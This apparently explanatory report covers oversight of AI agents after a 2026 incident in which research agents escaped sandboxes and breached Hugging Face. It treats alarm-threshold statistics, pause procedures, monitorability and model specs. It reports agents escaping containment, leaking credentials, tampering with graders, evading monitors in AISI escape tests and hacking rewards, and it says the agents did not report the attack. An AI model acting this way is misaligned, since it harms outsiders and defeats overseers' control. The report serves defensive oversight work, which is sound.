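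There is still a strong case for withholding the methods, because a working method would let attackers exploit the weakness and most organisations have not yet moved to the new standards. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is much weaker now that specialists have published plausible guesses. An organisation that withholds a finding should decide separately whether to withhold the methods and whether to withhold the names, and set a date for reviewing each decision. At least one reviewer should be an outside specialist who gains nothing from keeping the secret.

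## Calculating when an alarm justifies a halt

All three warnings in the chemistry group's run could have turned out harmless. Whether an alarm justifies a halt depends on the probability of danger, the cost of a false stop and the harm a justified stop would prevent. The dollar amounts, run counts and error rates in the worked examples are illustrative.

### The cost threshold

Call the probability that the run is dangerous p. Halting a harmless run wastes an amount C, so a halt has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. If a dangerous run continues, it does harm L that a halt would have averted, so continuing has an expected cost of p × L. Halting is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

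p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a false stop costs $50,000 in lost work and a justified stop averts $5 million of harm, the organisation should halt a run when the probability of harm exceeds 50,000 ÷ 5,050,000, or about 1%. It should therefore halt even a run that is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank, which can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

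Medicine has the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version, in which a doctor treats a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H). B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting L for B and C for H gives the formula above.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer a person's values from their threshold. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an engineer who halts a run only when danger seems more likely than not treats a missed intrusion as no worse than a false stop.

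L is easy to get wrong. A halt loses the night's work even if the run was dangerous, so L should be the harm averted minus that loss. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. If only half of all "dangerous" runs would actually hurt anyone, the organisation can halve p or L, but not both.

Each action has its own threshold, because C differs. If a brief pause costs $1,000 and averts the same $5 million loss, it is justified at a probability of 0.02% or higher. If halting a large training job costs $1 million, the threshold is about 17%.

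### When danger is rare

Suppose an organisation carries out 10,000 runs a day, one of them dangerous. Its monitor catches 95% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the monitor produces 0.95 real alerts and 10 false ones, so only about 9% of the alerts are real.

People often expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the danger is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this idea to computer security. In a small network with two intrusions a day among a million log records, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson thought staff would soon learn to ignore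 such a system, even if they had time to investigate every alarm.

Published tests of agent monitors often hide this problem by including far too many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. It also tested its own detectors on agents that had obeyed instructions planted by an outsider. One detector ranked an attacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it gave 12 false alerts for every real one.

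*StepShield* (2026) reports a better result for an AI judge that caught 95.4% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts were correct, but 8.1% of the agents in the test were rogue. The paper calls that base rate realistic, though it would be alarmingly high for a real laboratory. If one agent in 10,000 were rogue, the same judge would give nearly 600 false alerts for every correct one.

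### Adding a second check

A second check can be slower and more expensive because it examines only the few runs that the monitor flags. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 0.9 real alerts and 0.5 false ones a day, so about 64% of the confirmed alerts are real.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Before any alert, the odds of danger are 1 to 9,999. The monitor's alert is 950 times as likely in a dangerous run as in a harmless one (95% ÷ 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds by 950. If the second check confirms the alert, the odds rise by another factor of 19 (95% ÷ 5%). The final odds are about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of danger.

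With C at $1 million and a threshold of 17%, an alert justifies a halt only after the second check confirms it. Halting on the monitor's alerts alone would avert $4.75 million of harm but cost about $10 million a day in false stops. Waiting for confirmation would still avert about $4.5 million and cost $0.5 million.

With C at $50,000, the monitor's alert justifies a halt by itself, since 9% is well above the 1% threshold. A quick second check is still useful, because a flagged run that it clears has only about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and can resume under the rule. It is therefore sensible to pause at the alert, make the second check, and then halt or resume based on the result.

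Adding the second check means missing a dangerous run about every 10 days, instead of about every 20 with the monitor alone. The organisation should test the second check on alerts that the monitor has actually produced. If both programs read the same text, they may well make the same mistakes, and the multiplier of 19 would be too high.

### Repeated looks at the same run

An error rate is meaningless without its unit. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of runs is useful, but one that wrongly flags 0.1% of actions could raise a false alarm at every action. If the errors were independent, it would flag 86% of harmless runs that contain 2,000 actions each.

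Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers check the results before the trial ends. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist. Five equally spaced tests on the accumulating data have about a 14% chance of doing so at least once, which is lower than the 23% chance for five tests on separate data because each test reuses the earlier data. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, two looks at the data raised the false-positive rate above 8% and four raised it to about 11%.

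Trial designers therefore divide the 5% among all the looks. The O'Brien–Fleming method assigns very little of it to the early looks, when the data are few and unstable. *To continue or not to continue?*, the protocol for a trial of whether patients should stay on antipsychotic drugs after a first psychosis, sets limits for three looks. The trial can stop early if the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, is below 0.0021 at the first look or 0.0105 at the second. The limit at the final analysis is 0.025.

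Pocock's method instead keeps the limit roughly constant, which makes it easier to stop early. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* describes a drug trial that used Pocock's method for harm and the O'Brien–Fleming method for benefit, with checks after 25%, 50% and 75% of enrolment. At the first check, evidence of harm had to be 2.37 standard errors from no difference, while evidence of benefit had to be 4.33. The researchers chose the lower limit for harm because they did not need to prove harm definitively. A monitor for dangerous runs should follow the same principle, since an O'Brien–Fleming limit would make it least sensitive at the start of a run.

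These methods work best when researchers know roughly how many checks there will be. A research agent may run for an hour or a week, and its monitor may check it after every action. "Anytime-valid" methods are designed for this situation. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines the guarantee as keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring continues.

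*E-valuator* (2025) applies one such method to AI agents. After each step, the monitor divides the probability of the observations so far in an unsuccessful run by their probability in a successful one (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026). For a false-alarm limit of 5%, it raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. In a successful run, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how long the game lasts.

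The choice of test can greatly affect the false alarm rate. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes tests of monitors that look for changes in an AI system that grades other systems' work. A common rolling test gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An anytime-valid test gave false alarms on 3% and still detected 83% to 100% of the real changes.

The guarantee applies to each run separately, though. With 10,000 runs a day, a 5% limit allows up to 500 false alarms a day. Lowering that to 10 means setting the limit at 0.1% and waiting until the ratio reaches 1,000, and a dangerous agent may do its damage before then.

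### Adding up weak evidence

Most signs of danger are too weak to justify a halt on their own. Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test combines them. It adds up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds by each ratio, and ends when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

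Suppose an agent probes the edge of its sandbox in 1% of hours in a normal run and 10% in a dangerous one. An hour with probing adds ln(0.10 ÷ 0.01), or 2.30, to the total. A quiet hour is slightly more likely in a normal run, so it adds ln(0.90 ÷ 0.99), or −0.095.

For a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, Wald's limits are about 4.55 and −2.99. Two consecutive hours with probing bring the total to 4.60, which is above the upper limit, so the test classifies the run as dangerous. After 32 quiet hours, the total falls below the lower limit and the run counts as safe.

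Wald's test assumes that a run is either normal or dangerous throughout, but an agent might behave normally for two days and then discover a route out of its sandbox. If the monitor kept a running total, 100 quiet hours would bring it to −9.5, and it would then take seven consecutive hours of probing to reach the upper limit.

E. S. Page's cumulative sum, introduced in 1954, never falls below zero, so a long good record cannot hide a sudden change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes monitoring AI systems with methods from this family, which aim to detect a change quickly while limiting false alarms.

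In the probing example, suppose the total starts at zero and the alarm sounds at 4. The first event brings the total to 2.30. A second event after six quiet hours brings it to 4.03 and sets off the alarm, but after seven quiet hours it brings the total only to 3.94. If nothing else happens after the first event, the total returns to zero about a day later.

With these settings, a normal run would give a false alarm about once every 1,350 hours. If an agent turned dangerous while the total was at zero, the alarm would take 26 hours on average to go off. Both figures are poor for a large laboratory. If it ran 10,000 agents around the clock, it would get nearly 180 false alarms a day. Raising the alarm level to 6 would reduce the false alarms, but the alarm would then require at least three events and take even longer to go off.

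The cumulative sum is therefore best for weak signals and should not delay action on strong ones. For example, if an agent uses a credential nobody gave it in 1 of every 100,000 normal hours but 1 of every 100 dangerous hours, a single occurrence adds 6.9 to the sum and triggers the alarm immediately.

Different kinds of evidence can count toward the same total. In the chemistry group's run, the blocked download at 01:15 would not have brought the total to 4 by itself. If an unexplained jump in the score is also 10 times as likely in a dangerous hour, the download and the jump at 23:40 together bring it to about 4.5. Adding them is valid only if the two events are separate pieces of evidence. Five retries of the same failed download are one piece of evidence, and counting them as five would make the total much too high.

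### Escalation as optimal stopping

The cost threshold covers two options, halting and continuing. Optimal-stopping models add a third, waiting for more evidence before deciding. Several recent papers apply these models to an agent's decision to ask for help.

In Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, the helper is a stronger AI model. A small model works through a task in T steps and continually updates its estimated probability of success, B. Handing over costs γ, and the stronger model succeeds with probability q. Continuing costs κ per step, and a wrong final answer costs L. If the only choices at step t are to hand over now or finish alone, the small model should hand over when:

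B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, L is 1, κ is 0.002 and there are 40 steps. The threshold starts at about 0.83 and falls to 0.75. The small model succeeds on 60% of tasks, so it starts well below the threshold and hands over 62% of tasks at the first step.

A better policy also allows for waiting, and Shaikh calculates it backwards from the last step. Since another step adds a penalty of only 0.002 and may settle the question, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, then rises to 0.75. This policy got 96.0% of answers right and handed over 40% of the tasks, compared with 93.4% and 68% for the simpler rule.

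Waiting for more evidence is attractive here because only the final answer can do harm. A research agent can do irreversible damage at any step, so waiting would be reckless for boundary violations. It is more suitable for deciding whether an agent is too confused to finish a harmless task. For anything dangerous, the organisation can pause the run while it gathers the extra evidence.

Shaikh also finds that accurate probabilities matter more than a clever decision rule. When 30% of the failing cases in the simulation looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also asked for help less often because it was confident in the wrong answers. In a small test on 257 real programming tasks, handing over early raised accuracy from 62% to 75% and generated slightly less text than using the small model alone. That test used one fixed threshold, so it supports early escalation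 but provides little evidence about the value of the backward calculation.

Existing models do not reliably apply the right threshold by themselves. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a person, a model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. When the models were not told how bad each outcome was, they followed thresholds ranging from 53% to over 100%, and model size did not predict the threshold. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions. Stronger models have since appeared, but the result is a good reason to measure an agent's threshold before relying on it.

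When many agents rely on one person for answers, the downside of asking depends on who else is waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack a piece of information. An agent can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on it. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If the information has a 50% chance of being in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the chance of success is 25% on the first search, 17% on the second and 10% on the third.

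Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules. The model concerns missing information rather than danger, and it assumes the person always answers correctly. But the same reasoning applies to alarms, since half an hour spent on a doubtful alarm also delays the response to the next one.

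### What the arithmetic cannot settle

The example's rate of one dangerous run in 10,000 is an assumption. Nobody knows the real rate, and a tenfold error in either direction changes the decision.

| Dangerous runs | Real alerts, monitor alone | Real alerts, after second check | When to halt if C is $50,000 | When to halt if C is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 95% | At the monitor's alert | At the monitor's alert |
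| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 64% | At the monitor's alert | After the second check |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 15% | After the second check | Not even after both |

Reviewing past runs narrows the range of plausible rates slowly. If staff read 10,000 runs in full and found nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous runs could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Anthropic initially found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of its evaluation runs, but those runs were hacking exercises, so the figure may not apply to ordinary research.

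The rate also depends on how long an agent keeps trying. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models each attempt as having four possible outcomes, in which the agent finishes, stops safely, escapes or continues. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of an escape and a 0.9% chance of ending some other way, an organisation can allow at most ten attempts to keep the total risk of escape below 1%. With no limit on attempts, the risk rises to 10%. Bouke checked 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that none had published everything needed to estimate these probabilities.

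Catastrophic losses cause a different difficulty, because the threshold approaches zero as L grows. With C at $50,000 and one dangerous run in 10,000, the rule means halting every run, with or without an alarm, once L exceeds about $500 million. That may be right if a run could do so much damage, but it is an argument for better containment before the run starts, which no alarm setting can provide. Many people would also reject a dollar figure for L when the harm is death or irreversible damage. An organisation can instead set a maximum acceptable probability of a missed stop and find the cheapest rule that stays within it.

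The formula also does not specify whose losses count. The company pays for a false stop, but much of the harm from failing to stop when necessary falls on outsiders. If the company counts only its own losses, and those are a tenth of the $5 million, its threshold rises from 1% to 9%. Someone without a stake in the run should therefore choose L before the run produces a result that the company may want to protect.

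The calculations also assume that introducing the rule does not change how agents behave. If training penalises an agent for every alarm, it may learn to avoid the trigger rather than the dangerous conduct. If a dangerous agent probed in only 1% of hours, as a normal one does, the cumulative sum could not distinguish them at any alarm level. Of the 11 detector evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, only one tested attackers who adapted to the detector. Agents may also behave differently if they know how many attempts they have left, and Bouke found that 90 of the 102 evaluations did not establish whether the agent knew this. An organisation should keep at least one monitor whose alarms never affect training, and recalculate the likelihood ratios for each new model, because the old ones come from agents that had not yet learned the rule.

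## Monitoring a run and giving people authority to stop it

An alert that justifies stopping a run helps only if it reaches someone who can stop it in time. On 27 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue. OpenAI and Anthropic both rebuilt their monitoring that summer. OpenAI gives its staff half an hour to judge a serious alert before it expects them to pause the run, whereas Anthropic's test environments stop the agent first and then call a person.

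### OpenAI's route from detector to pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how a serious case should move through the system:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power the further a case goes. These examine the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
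3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity has surfaced.
4. If the agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff, at any hour.
5. If the staff cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June the responders needed a reason to stop the evaluation, whereas under the new rule they would have needed proof that the alert was false to keep it running. They could not have found any, because the agents were moving around OpenAI's network. The rule still depends on people obeying it. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's wording leaves it to the staff.

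OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 7 August, when it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level, it extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools. The requirement would have covered the ExploitGym runs of July. It does not cover weaker models, but a model can pass Sol's level during training. A team should therefore apply the monitoring from the start of any run that might end above that level.

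OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it during training. If a training run uses half its compute for inference, monitoring adds about 10% to the total. Using the compute-heavy investigators only on suspicious cases keeps the figure down, but the investigators never receive anything that the first detectors miss.

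A permanent overhead of this size gives managers a reason to exempt runs that look safe, and the July evaluations showed how badly a run's safety can be misjudged.

### Anthropic's automatic block

The classifier that Anthropic built to block escape attempts in its internal evaluations also reacts when a model unexpectedly obtains internet access. The agent stops without anyone having to respond to an alert, and a person is responsible for finding out what happened.

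Anthropic uses a similar classifier in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, with changes meant to keep training from strengthening behaviour that evades it. For most other internal use of its frontier agents, the company has expanded offline monitoring, which reviews work after it is done. It had previously monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. That helps explain why break-ins that began in April were discovered only in July.

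The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also moved to real-time monitoring after one of its cyber tests went wrong. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made real-time monitoring one of three conditions for resuming them. It was ready to restart most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

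An automatic block is fast, but it works only for conduct that engineers can define in advance. A false block does little harm in an evaluation, which staff can repeat, but does more in the middle of a long experiment. OpenAI's investigators can weigh a whole sequence of events that no single rule would catch, but they take longer. The two methods work well together. OpenAI already has a version of the automatic block in Codex, its coding product, where a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions before the agent can take them. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July attack, this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

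Both systems eventually rely on human judgment, which can be wrong even when the software is right. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long. By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the software flagged. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

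### An hour against the speed of the July agents

OpenAI's two half-hours add up to an hour, and the first starts only when the monitoring system detects something. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report lets us compare that hour with how fast the agents acted in July.

| Step | Time (UTC) | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the public internet | 8 July, 00:06 | – |
| An agent shares exposed credentials of Hugging Face users | 10 July, 09:41 | 57 hours 35 minutes |
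| An agent uploads a malicious file to Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:35 | 18 hours 54 minutes |
| Hugging Face's systems return confidential information | 11 July, 04:38 | 3 minutes |
| Credentials for Hugging Face's own systems appear on the message board | 11 July, 05:04 | 26 minutes |
| An agent runs its own command on those systems | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 hours 3 minutes |

The credentials were shared 29 minutes after the upload. If the upload had been the first thing the monitor noticed, and each stage had taken its full half-hour, the pause would have come at 05:35, when the credentials had already been on the board for 31 minutes. Pausing the agent that found them would not have stopped the others from using them. Even a five-minute response would have been too late to prevent the first leak.

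But an hour would have been enough after either of the first two steps. It would also have been enough after the credentials appeared, since the agents took another 11 hours to run a command of their own. So the monitor's speed matters less than how early in the sequence it raises the alarm.

That is why OpenAI's claim about its present monitor, which it improved with hindsight, matters. If the breach began with the leak at 04:38, a page sent more than a day earlier would have come before any agent shared the users' credentials.

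The alert of 19 July came at 12:03, so the second half-hour limit would have required a pause by 12:33. Pausing by then would have prevented the agents from reading OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool. But the alert concerned unusual account activity, and the responders only later connected it with ExploitGym, so at 12:33 they might not have known which run to pause.

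A security alert often identifies an account or a machine, but the responder needs the name of a run to stop it. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or type of test. Until such tools exist, an organisation should at least keep a current list of which runs can reach each shared server. The responder can then pause every run that can reach the affected server and work out afterwards which one was responsible.

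The timeline also supports dividing the work between software and people. Paging someone is fast enough for early signs such as unexpected internet access. But software has to block irreversible steps, such as uploading a file to an outside system or using an unfamiliar credential, without waiting for a person to review them.

### One person or several

Giving one person the authority to stop a run makes it clear who is responsible and lets that person act without waiting for anyone. But that person may be asleep or misjudge the alert, and an impatient manager can overrule one person more easily than several.

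Paging several people provides a backup and brings in more knowledge. But each may assume somebody else is dealing with the alert, or they may spend the half-hour disagreeing. OpenAI pages three teams but did not specify in its August publications whose view prevails if they disagree.

Much depends on whether any one of them can act alone. Suppose the system pages three people, and each has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes. The chance that at least one answers is

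1 − 0.1^3 = 99.9%

The chance that all three answer is

0.9^3 ≈ 73%

If any of them can pause the run, the organisation will almost always have somebody available. If all three must agree, the run continues for more than ten minutes in over a quarter of cases simply because someone has not picked up the phone. (The calculation assumes that their absences are unrelated. A fault in the paging service would silence all three.)

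Dismissing an alert should be harder than acting on it. A sensible arrangement lets anyone who is paged pause the run alone, names one person to lead the response, and requires two people from different teams to agree before dismissing the alert as false. Harmless alerts would take longer to clear this way, so the arrangement is worth reserving for the most serious category.

### Safety staff or the research team

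The research team usually knows best what a run is supposed to do. Its members can recognise within minutes that an odd connection belongs to a new data tool, while a safety engineer might need all night to work that out. They also know what work they would lose by pausing the run. But they want the result and may have a deadline, so they have a reason to accept the first harmless explanation.

Safety and security staff have less to gain than researchers from continuing a run. But they lack context, so they may stop runs too often or defer to the researchers, who sound more certain. A safety team that stops many harmless runs will find it harder to get cooperation later.

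The research team should supply the evidence, and someone outside the team should judge whether it is enough to clear the alert. In the overnight run, the chemistry group could explain why the agent might have needed the blocked file, but the engineer on call would decide whether the explanation was good enough. If nobody from the group answered, the engineer would keep the run paused.

Written thresholds can make it easier for whoever is on duty to decide whether to stop a run. OpenAI plans to set levels of severity for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. The most severe would require immediate containment, while less severe misbehaviour could be corrected later in the same run or before the next one. If senior staff approved a threshold months earlier, a junior responder can apply it with much less fear of overreacting.

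### Whether the run continues while people decide

Under OpenAI's procedure, the agent keeps running after staff are paged unless they decide to pause it or cannot clear the alert within half an hour. The case for letting the run continue is that most alerts are false when danger is rare, and that pausing a large training run leaves thousands of processors idle. Frequent interruptions may also tempt managers to make the monitor less sensitive.

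The case for pausing at once is that an agent can do a lot in half an hour. At one action every 30 seconds, it would take 60 actions, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.7 needed to get from a real company's website to its users' data.

For a single agent, pausing at once is clearly better. An organisation with thousands of runs and 10 false alerts a day would lose at most five hours of running time a day if it paused each affected run for half an hour. Pausing a large training job is much more disruptive, and a narrower measure may be enough. The system could suspend only the agent that set off the alarm, or cut off its tools and network access while training continues elsewhere. But if staff suspect that training itself is strengthening the behaviour, the whole job has to pause.

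### When nobody answers the page

OpenAI said in August that it was building infrastructure to terminate evaluations if paged staff do not respond within a short time. The main advantage is that runs would stop even when nobody is awake. The responder also would not have to justify the stop to colleagues, since nobody chose it. If an attack set off 50 alerts at once, the runs that nobody had time to look at would still stop.

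Ending a run automatically can destroy work, or the state that investigators need to examine. An automatic pause avoids most of this loss, because a person can still resume the run or end it in the morning. Staff may also come to rely on the timer and stop answering alerts. To discourage this, managers can review every timeout as a failure of the on-call system, even when the alert was harmless. Anyone who learned how to set off the alarm, whether an outsider or an agent, could also use it to shut down legitimate research.

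The timer should start when the system issues the alert, so that a failed text message does not delay it. It should also run on a machine the agents cannot reach, since an agent that controlled the timer could keep resetting it.

A timer would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the staff did answer that alert. To cover such cases, the rule has to require staff to record why they dismissed an alert, and require the responders to review the run again if the same behaviour recurs. Repeated alerts about one run should also go to somebody more senior who did not make the original decision.

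### Models are becoming harder to monitor

All these arrangements assume that a monitor can recognise dangerous behaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Recent studies suggest monitorability is declining.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, since a model that cannot choose what its reasoning shows will struggle to hide a plan there. In May, AISI warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models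 monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports some of the results. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model had solved problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

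In another test, researchers asked models to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the tests, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The newest model in the test, from a developer AISI did not name, reached 32%, so the rate has not risen steadily. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that its decline will reverse by itself.

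OpenAI's researchers reached a similar conclusion in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Better basic training and some design changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve the second. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but they come from the ordinary methods of making models more capable, so companies are unlikely to avoid the problem without trying.

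Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) raises an older objection, that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Pachocki replied that OpenAI designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning. Such precautions can fail. Anthropic also tries hard to avoid training on written reasoning, because that could teach a model to hide its thinking, but it found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally included such training.

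The July agents still wrote openly about trying to fool the automated graders, and OpenAI found no case in which their tampering altered the records that its monitors used. Chain-of-thought monitoring is therefore well worth doing for now, but an organisation should not make it the only way to trigger a stop. Detectors that inspect internal activity do not depend on the model writing anything down, and network filters do not depend on interpreting the model at all.

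The monitors may also be a weakness. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to test whether the monitors cover every internal use, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether there is good reason to trust them.

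The case for pausing by default also gets stronger as runs become harder to monitor, because responders will have less evidence and will conclusively resolve fewer alerts within half an hour. If a run continues until somebody proves it dangerous, the organisation will miss more dangerous runs. Pausing until somebody shows that the alert was false will cause more false stops, but these at least appear in the organisation's accounts and give it a reason to improve the monitor.

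## Getting the agent to stop or report by itself

Monitors and on-call staff have to notice trouble from outside, but an agent can sometimes recognise it while working. In July 2026, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few declined to take part, but none told a person. A developer can change its agents' instructions and training rewards, though experiments suggest that neither will reliably make an agent stop.

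### What developers tell their agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies on a chain of command: OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) leaves more to the model's judgement and explains the reasons for its rules.

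| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Ask before irreversible steps. Independent work needs a time limit, after which it ends unless the user renews it | Ask before potentially destructive steps, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay |
| Refusing | Decline instructions that conflict with a higher level of the chain of command | Decline openly, as a "conscientious objector" |
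| Reporting | Tell the user about side effects, but do not act as a whistleblower on its own initiative | Tell the people it works for about dangerous behaviour by any AI, even unasked. For now, do not go to outsiders without authorisation |
| Accepting a halt | Never adopt avoiding shutdown as a goal | Object if it disagrees, but never resist through deception or sabotage |

Neither company wants an agent to resist a halt. They differ most on reporting, because Anthropic explicitly asks Claude to report other AIs. An agent that followed this guidance in July would have told OpenAI's staff about the message board.

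Both documents also cover instructions and approvals that may lack authority. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, an agent should treat anything it reads in a file or a tool's output as information rather than instructions. Under Anthropic's, an agent should treat an approval relayed by another agent that lacks the authority to give it as only a report that someone approved, and should be suspicious of claims of urgency.

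OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company prefers a chain of command. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This is a good argument about contested values, but it matters less when an agent has found a security flaw in its sandbox, since nobody in the chain of command wants the agent to exploit it.

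In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, which brings OpenAI closer to Anthropic's approach.

The 2025 document covers the models that power OpenAI's products. The research model that led the July intrusion was never meant to become a product, and its training had rewarded quite different behavior.

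### Why training for persistence works against stopping

Companies train agents to persist because hard problems can often be solved only after many failed attempts. But if the reward depends only on finishing the task, an agent that gives up and says so gets nothing, while one that finishes by a forbidden method may get the full reward.

OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a practice social media site that gave it no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, took control of the underlying machine and changed the time, and received a reward for doing so. This kind of probing became more common as training went on. In another task, an agent broke into a hidden program to copy it, briefly considered whether this was allowed, and then reasoned, "We just need solve. Fine."

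OpenAI sometimes set an impossible task without knowing it. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. It worked on the problem for a long time, and tried and failed to get out through the package server. Four days later, another agent left the first note on the message board.

ExploitGym had the same problem on a larger scale. Its 198 never-solved tasks accounted for 93% of those discussed on the message board, from which Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the 700 others:

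(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, and OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do.

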